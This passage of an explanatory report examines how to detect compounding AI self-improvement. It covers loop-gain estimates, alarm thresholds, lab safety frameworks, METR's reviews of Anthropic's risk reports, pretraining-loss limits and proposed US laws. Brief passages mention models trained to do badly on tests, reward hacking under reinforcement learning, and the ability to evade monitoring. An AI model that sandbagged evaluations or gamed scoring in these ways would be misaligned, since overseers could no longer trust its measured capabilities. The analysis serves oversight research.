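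|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 11 | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| 12 | 1.1 | 0.86 | 0.30 |

The next table gives the estimated loop gain with a 90 percent band. For simplicity, the example weights all quarters equally and assumes the analyst knows the typical size of the shocks. The last column shows the estimate for the second history if the analyst leaves out the time trend.

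| Quarters of data | Compounding | Time trend only | Time trend only, *h* left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.96 (0.49 to 3.42) | 0.76 (−0.71 to 2.22) | 1.21 |
| 8 | 1.41 (0.75 to 2.07) | 0.21 (−0.45 to 0.87) | 1.01 |
| 10 | 1.32 (0.84 to 1.81) | 0.12 (−0.36 to 0.61) | 0.94 |
| 12 | 1.19 (0.87 to 1.51) | −0.01 (−0.33 to 0.31) | 0.79 |

After a year and a half, the estimates are useless. After two years, the analyst can rule out compounding in the second history. The two bands stop overlapping in the tenth quarter, when efficiency in the first history is already growing about twice as fast as in the second. Even after three years, the band for the first history extends below one, so the analyst would know that AI's research matters but not that its returns compound.

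Leaving out the time trend produces a loop gain of 1.21 after six quarters in a history with no loop, which would set off a false alarm. Nordhaus warned about the same error in energy models.

The example works only because AI effort changes pace, which separates its effect from the time trend. It also assumes small shocks. Public capability scores are typically off by about 1.5 points, or a third of a doubling, so the measured change between two models would be off by almost half a doubling. Because that error is nearly five times the assumed shock, the bands would still overlap after three years. A useful indicator therefore needs efficiency measurements from inside the labs.

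### How soon could a doubled pace be detected?

Outsiders can at least watch a capability index for a change of pace. Suppose an index has long risen by 14 points a year and then starts rising by 28. Suppose also that a new model appears every two months and each score has an independent error of 1.5 points. The analyst fits a line to the new models alone, so that one unusually large model is not mistaken for a lasting rise in pace.

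For *n* models spaced *d* years apart, the standard error of the slope is

(*σ*/*d*) × √(12 / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))),

where *σ* is the error of one score. With four models, this comes to 4.0 points a year. An alarm level of 21 points a year, halfway between the old slope and the new one, then gives a 4 percent chance of a false alarm and a 4 percent chance of missing the doubling. Detection takes eight months. By then the index is about 9 points above its old trend, equivalent to an extra fourfold increase in effective compute.

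If each score were off by 3 points, reaching about the same reliability would take a year. With the original error but a new model every month, it would take six months. Real delays would be longer because the old slope is uncertain and the errors are not fully independent.

A higher alarm level makes false alarms rarer but leaves more real changes undetected. The table assumes that the analyst runs the test on the latest four models whenever a new one appears.

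| Alarm level, points a year | False alarms per test | Average time between false alarms | Chance of missing a doubling after eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 16% | 1 year | 0.7% |
| 21 | 4% | 4 years | 4% |
| 24 | 0.7% | 25 years | 16% |

Consecutive tests share three of their four models, so false alarms would tend to come in clusters.

Better measurement cannot remove the delay entirely. Li and colleagues model research as a series of improvements that arrive at random, each of which makes the next arrive sooner. They calculate how many improvements an ideal observer must see to tell this from a constant rate of arrival. For small improvements the number is about

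(12*z*²)^(1/3) × *ℓ*^(−2/3),

where *ℓ* is the rise in the logarithm of the arrival rate with each improvement, and *z* is 1.64 for a 5 percent risk of error. Their illustrative parameters imply a loop gain of about 1.4 and an efficiency that at first doubles every 4.5 months. If each improvement adds 5 percent, the formula gives about 45 improvements, which take roughly ten months to arrive. In the same model, efficiency becomes infinite after about 17 months on average. An observer who saw every improvement the moment it happened would therefore use up more than half of the available time just to be sure.

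### Crossing the threshold slowly

Returns that have only just begun to compound may be almost invisible. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* writes the loop gain as

*R* = *χ* × *a* / *σ*,

where *a* is how much better AI could raise research productivity, *χ* is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, review and the training of the next model, and *σ* is now the rate at which research gets harder. The pace of progress does not appear in the formula, so a lab can progress quickly with *R* below one or slowly with *R* above one.

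Suppose a lab makes an unexpected gain. If *R* is above one, the lab's lead over its old path widens, and near the threshold it grows at the yearly rate

*vσ*(*R* − 1) / (1 + *vσRτ*),

where *v* is the speed of progress and *τ* is the delay before a gain helps further research. If efficiency triples every year, *σ* is 1 and the delay is half a year, a loop gain of 1.2 takes about five years to double the lead. A loop gain of 2 takes about 15 months. A chart of capabilities could therefore look ordinary for years after the crossing, which is why the indicator has to estimate the feedback itself.

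Rising difficulty can also push the loop gain back below one. In one of the paper's scenarios, the gain rises slightly above one, then falls back below it before AI reaches the level the paper labels artificial general intelligence. AI still reaches that level after 13 years instead of 24. The parameters are illustrative, but the scenario shows that a slowdown after an alarm would not prove the alarm false.

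The delay also limits how explosive the feedback can become. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time each pass through the loop takes the generation time, and argues that growth cannot reach infinity in finite time unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Li and colleagues reach a similar result for a fixed delay. With a loop gain of 2 and a half-year delay, a lead can double at most once every six months, however fast the research is in between. Labs should therefore report the time between successive internal models along with the loop-gain data.

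### Why the alarm should sound below one

A loop gain below one still multiplies progress. At a loop gain of 0.8, a 1 percent improvement in efficiency eventually becomes 5 percent. An indicator that triggered only at a loop gain of one would therefore miss a large but bounded acceleration.

The loop gain will probably also rise while people measure it and decide what to do. Suppose it rises by 0.2 a year as automation spreads. The data behind an estimate are seven months old on average, collecting and checking them takes two more months, and the response takes a year to prepare. The gain rises by 0.35 in those 21 months, so preparation has to begin when the data reflect a true gain of 0.65 for the response to be ready by the time the gain reaches 1.

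Measurement error lowers the alarm level further. With a standard error of 0.2, the alarm level has to be 0.32 for the alarm to have a 95 percent chance of sounding when the true gain is 0.65. If AI research had no effect, the alarm would still sound about 5 percent of the time.

These rates and delays are invented, but they show how small the margin may be. The first calibration by Cunningham and colleagues gave a loop gain of 0.56, already above the alarm level of 0.32. Counting human work as only a third of research effort lowers the gain to 0.19, which is below that level. A low alarm level can also cause false alarms. If the true gain settled at 0.4 and never rose again, about two thirds of the estimates would still exceed the alarm level. The first alarm should therefore lead to a limited response, such as an outside assessment with access to better data, and larger measures should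 wait for a higher reading.

Li and colleagues give another reason to act early. In their model, the date of the explosion is random even when every parameter is known. If improvements come in doublings, then to have a 95 percent chance of being ready, a response that takes a year has to start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. If efficiency triples every year, it doubles every 7.6 months, which leaves a little time. If it grows tenfold a year, as in the fastest estimate, it doubles every 3.6 months, and a year-long response would probably need to have started already. This applies only if returns are compounding as strongly as the model assumes.

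An indicator for a single lab can also miss compounding that depends on several labs improving one another. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows that labs can compound together even when none would alone. For example, if each of two similar labs has a gain of 0.7 from its own improvements and 0.4 from the other's, their combined gain is 1.1. Analysts would need to either fit the equation to the whole industry as well or lower the alarm threshold for each lab.

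### Would the data settle the argument?

Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not resolve the dispute over automated AI research, because each side can explain away evidence against its view. People who expect fast progress can blame a model's struggles with a mouse and keyboard on the software that connects it to the computer. If models take over more research tasks, people who expect slow progress can reply that those tasks were unusually easy to describe and grade. The workshop participants still thought collecting indicators would be highly valuable.

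The warning is sound for long-range forecasts, because a loop gain of 0.6 today could later rise past one or plateau. But the two sides predict different results for the next few readings. *b*(A) should fall as AI effort expands if AI is using up the easy tasks, but hold steady or rise if each advance opens up more of the research process. Analysts could publish the equation, data sources and alarm level beforehand, so that nobody could change the test after seeing the result.

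This works best when the two gains being compared are far apart. In the invented data, two and a half years were enough to tell a gain of 1.2 from no feedback. Telling 1.2 from 0.9 with the same reliability as the four-model test would take four to five times as much variation in AI effort as the full three years contained.

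## Which safety thresholds depend on these measurements, and do they work?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each said how far AI must speed up or take over AI research before they take extra precautions. Their thresholds refer to the pace of AI progress or to how much of a researcher's work AI can do, and none uses a loop gain.

### Anthropic's threshold

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, took effect on July 8. Anthropic would cross the policy's threshold for automated research if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if there were a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress.

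Anthropic would call an acceleration dramatic if it observed or expected overall AI capabilities to improve at twice the fastest rate it had seen over at least three generations of models before AI contributed significantly to research. The new rate must also be double what Anthropic would expect without AI's help, and automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration".

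The doubling applies to the growth rate of effective compute, not to researchers' productivity. If effective compute previously grew 9-fold a year, it would now have to grow about 81-fold a year.

Anthropic has revised this definition twice since it rewrote the policy in February. In April, it clarified what it meant by doubling the rate of progress. In July, it excluded cases where AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stays constant or falls. For example, suppose a lab was gaining 15 capability points a year, and research has become so much harder that it would now gain only 10 without AI, but with AI it gains 20. AI has doubled the pace compared with having no AI, but the lab is only a third faster than before, so it has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic reasons that whatever is slowing progress may keep offsetting AI's help. It concedes that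 the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last rewritten in April 2025, has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, sustained for several months. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

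The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets separate levels for acceleration and automation. A model reaches the acceleration level when developers have used it to speed up AI development and progress is substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

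| Threshold | Quantity measured | Baseline | Part AI must play | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Pace of overall capabilities | Fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much | Plausibly a substantial part | Planned safety work, and outside review of heavily redacted reports |
| OpenAI, High | Help to each researcher | Researchers in 2024 | All of the help | No release until the risks are low enough |
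| OpenAI, Critical | Time per generation of progress | Pace in 2024 | Full automation of research | Safeguards during development, and a halt until they exist |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Pace of AI progress | Historical rates | Use of the model must have sped up development | Stronger security and a reviewed safety case |

Anthropic would not have to stop training models if it crossed its threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its safety roadmap, including complete logs of all critical AI development work and unusually ambitious security research. Anthropic calls the roadmap's contents public goals rather than hard commitments, and it had already launched the security projects by April.

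Anthropic has stricter recommendations for the whole industry. A developer past the threshold should be able to show, for example, that even its own chief executive could not misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic won't commit to following these recommendations unless others do too, because it fears that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace of development. It promises to delay development, if necessary, only when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, or when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to equal.

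OpenAI's Critical level has a stronger consequence, but it could come very late if the company relied on the speed test. Three months at five times the old pace produces as much progress as 15 months at the old pace. Under Cotra's assumptions, used above for Anthropic, and with training and experiment compute growing at their old rates, reaching the faster pace would require algorithms to improve nine times as fast and researchers to be about 81 times as productive. The criterion of a superhuman research scientist is meant to give an earlier warning, but the forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI has not said how to distinguish such a system from today's models, which already exceed people at some narrow tasks.

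OpenAI's handling of cybersecurity suggests that it may not wait for proof that a model has crossed a threshold. In 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities under the framework. If it applied the same standard to self-improvement, it would have to show that a model was below the threshold, rather than leaving critics to show that the model was above it.

### Anthropic's threshold in use

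In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR agreed with the conclusion but judged the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

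The next report came out on August 14 and covered the period to July 15 (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. According to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company was noticeably less confident than before because its best task-based tests had also saturated.

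In the public version, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled its pace (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". That sentence would have changed how readers understood the public version.

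METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator from the private figures. It thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure. Telling them apart would take about four and a half years with the index and errors assumed in the earlier detection example.

The August report also covered Model 2, a system Anthropic uses only internally. It scored 1.5 points higher on AECI than Mythos 5, a gain equal to about a month of progress. But it scored much higher than Mythos Preview on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suspects that Anthropic deliberately left out many general skills because of the model's purpose. If so, an index of overall capabilities is a poor basis for the threshold, since a lab could greatly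 improve its models' ability to do research while the index rose at an ordinary pace.

In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Days later, METR published its review of the August report. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed what it called Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

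These statements can largely be reconciled. Anthropic's threshold covers a doubling that it *expects* as well as one it has observed, so "may imminently meet" and "has met" differ little. The low risk rating is also compatible with an early warning, which should come before the danger. But 16 weeks passed between the date the August report covered and METR's public judgement about it. At 30 points a year, a lab gains about nine points in that time, equivalent to a fourfold increase in effective compute.

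### What a doubled pace can and cannot show

The two invented laboratories, A and B, whose yearly gains double at first, would both pass Anthropic's test of pace in the second year, although only B's returns might be compounding. Anthropic tries to separate such cases by requiring that the trend seem likely to produce even greater acceleration, but it gives no method for judging this. Judging it would require an estimate of the loop gain or at least one more year of data.

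Anthropic's July revision could also make the threshold miss compounding. If a chip shortage hides a lab's accelerating algorithmic progress, as in the earlier example, the lab stays below the threshold. If the shortage then ends, a large acceleration appears at once, and the lab has had no time to prepare. Measuring algorithmic efficiency separately from training compute would reveal the acceleration earlier.

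The companies were right to tie their baselines to a period before AI helped much. If each year's pace were compared only with the previous year's, a lab could gain 15, 22, 33 and 49 points in successive years without ever doubling its pace from one year to the next. But someone still has to decide when AI's contribution became significant, and the measured speedup depends on that choice. In the public ECI scores, Anthropic's pace since October 2025 is 1.4 times its pace over the preceding year and a half, and 1.7 times its pace from July 2023 to March 2024, though that earlier period contains too few models to satisfy Anthropic's rule.

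Using the fastest earlier pace makes the threshold harder to reach than it appears, because random errors make some periods look faster than they were. Suppose a lab has always gained 14 points a year and releases models four months apart, with errors of 1.5 points in their measured scores. Among four separate stretches of three models each, the fastest will on average appear to have gained about 17 points a year. Doubling that would require almost 35 points a year, about 2.5 times the lab's true pace.

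Anthropic also hasn't said how confident it must be that the true ratio exceeds 2 before it responds. METR's main estimate from AECI is 1.9, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which implies roughly a 40 percent chance that the true ratio is above 2. If future estimates have similar error bands, a company that acts on a 5 percent chance would respond at an estimate of about 1.4, while one that waits for 95 percent confidence would respond at about 2.4. Unless Anthropic sets the required confidence in advance, it could choose its response after seeing the estimate.

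AI's share of the speedup is even less certain. METR credits AI with about 80 percent of the extra progress, which means AI alone sped Anthropic up about 1.7-fold. This is less than a doubling, but the policy requires only that a doubling be substantially due to automation. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, and that one person thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Anthropic's definition explicitly distinguishes automation from other causes, including extra staff, so outsiders would need the company's headcount and compute records to determine how much AI contributed.

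### Limits based on pretraining loss

A limit on the *level* of a model's capability avoids some of these problems because it needs no earlier baseline and applies whether progress came from AI, new staff or more chips. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes using pretraining loss to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own loss record as a first step.

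Under the proposal, as Kaplan summarises it, labs would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each lab would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, and that Pachocki places the next window of capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

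How soon a lab would reach such a limit depends on which rate of progress in OpenAI's record continues. Loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months at the rate Cotra and Denain measured for the period since February 2026, but would take nearly three years at the earlier rate. A limit is therefore useful even if nobody can predict the pace, because it would take effect at the same loss either way.

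Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that labs need shared measures but sees three drawbacks to using loss. It leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, labs can manipulate it, and limiting it could push them towards a more dangerous way of developing AI.

The figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's reply, show how much a loss limit could miss.

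| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. The pattern also appears in Anthropic's models. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same loss, while their AECI scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

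Labs could manipulate loss by changing how they train a model or format the test, or even just by choosing a different tokenizer. With 10 percent fewer tokens, a loss of 0.70 per token becomes 0.78, an increase larger than the difference between 0.76 and 0.70. Measuring loss per character would prevent this, but a lab could still train its models to do badly on the test.

Kaplan's third concern is that labs under a pretraining limit would expand reinforcement learning instead, which "may be a more dangerous path". Models trained with reinforcement learning can learn to score well without doing what the designers of the scoring method wanted. This concern applies most strongly to a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki's proposal allows for other measurements. Kaplan and Pachocki disagree mostly about how heavily to weigh loss against those measurements.

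Anthropic wants to measure overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, and to share data with OpenAI and others. Measuring the speed-up would bring back the problems of baselines and attribution. A limit on loss combined with a limit on overall capability would be easier to apply, and the measured speed-up could be used to estimate how much time the labs have left to prepare.

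Mowshowitz considers perplexity useful despite its faults. He urged Anthropic to publish its own scores, and it did so four days later. He argues that scores need not be comparable between companies at first, because the change between a company's successive models matters more. Those changes are enough to track one company's pace, but a limit shared by all companies would need comparable scores, since a loss of 0.70 on OpenAI's code has no fixed meaning on Anthropic's.

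### Who checks the measurements?

The Rupture Brief points out that under both proposals, the labs would score themselves on their own private code. Kaplan suggests placing evaluators inside the labs and using independent testers, and thinks scrutiny from regulators might deter manipulation. OpenAI has had outside evaluators for biological and cyber risks. But according to the forum post on OpenAI's red line, the GPT-5.5 system card lists none for self-improvement, the only tracked category without one.

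Anthropic has given METR several kinds of access, on different terms. For a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview and ten business days of access to the model (METR, 2026). The terms of three recent publications show how much control Anthropic kept.

| METR publication | Anthropic's rights | How Anthropic used them |
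|---|---|---|
| Summary on Mythos 5.1, September | Review and edit the text | METR approved the final wording |
| Review of misalignment risk, October | Veto or redact it | No redactions, only minor changes |
| Assessment of research acceleration, November | Redact non-public information | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

A company's right to veto a review can influence what the reviewer writes even if the company never uses it, because the reviewer knows about it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic had this right and reports that none of the reviewers' conclusions changed during Anthropic's review. The reviewers expected different terms in future.

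For the November assessment, METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, and it could say where a redaction mattered. It did not ask to try the unreleased models. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other labs go faster. METR did not endorse this reasoning, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

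McCandlish's argument has some merit. Publishing a method that makes training much more efficient could speed up the whole industry, which the safety policy is meant to guard against. But this is a better reason to hide methods than to hide every measurement of their effect. Anthropic could publish its yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency relative to an earlier year, with an error band, without revealing the methods. The drawback is that competitors would still learn how much improvement was possible.

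Anthropic promises a fuller outside review if it significantly redacts the public report once its models have crossed the threshold for automated AI research. At least one reviewer would see each section with only legally necessary redactions. The reviewers could not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they would publish their views on the risk analysis and the redactions.

The weakness is that Anthropic decides whether it has crossed the threshold. If it wrongly concludes that it hasn't, it doesn't have to get the review that could correct the mistake. As a partial safeguard, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can request a review at any time. It would be simpler to require one whenever the estimated speed-up exceeds a lower figure, such as 1.5. Anthropic says that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

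### Proposed US laws

Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks lawmakers should see METR's full report. A subpoena would reveal the evidence once, but a threshold needs regular measurements from every leading lab.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals before Congress in early December, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in what the regulator could require.

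Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A release rule is better suited to products than to automated research, because a lab can use a system like Model 2 to build its successors without releasing it.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to addressing the measurement problem. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could in principle see internal models and the records needed to separate AI's contribution from that of new staff and chips. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The regulator would have to choose a capability scale, a baseline and an acceptable margin of error to enforce such a limit, because companies could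 otherwise dispute almost any measurement. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, during which a lab working at twice its old pace would make as much progress as it used to make in three years.
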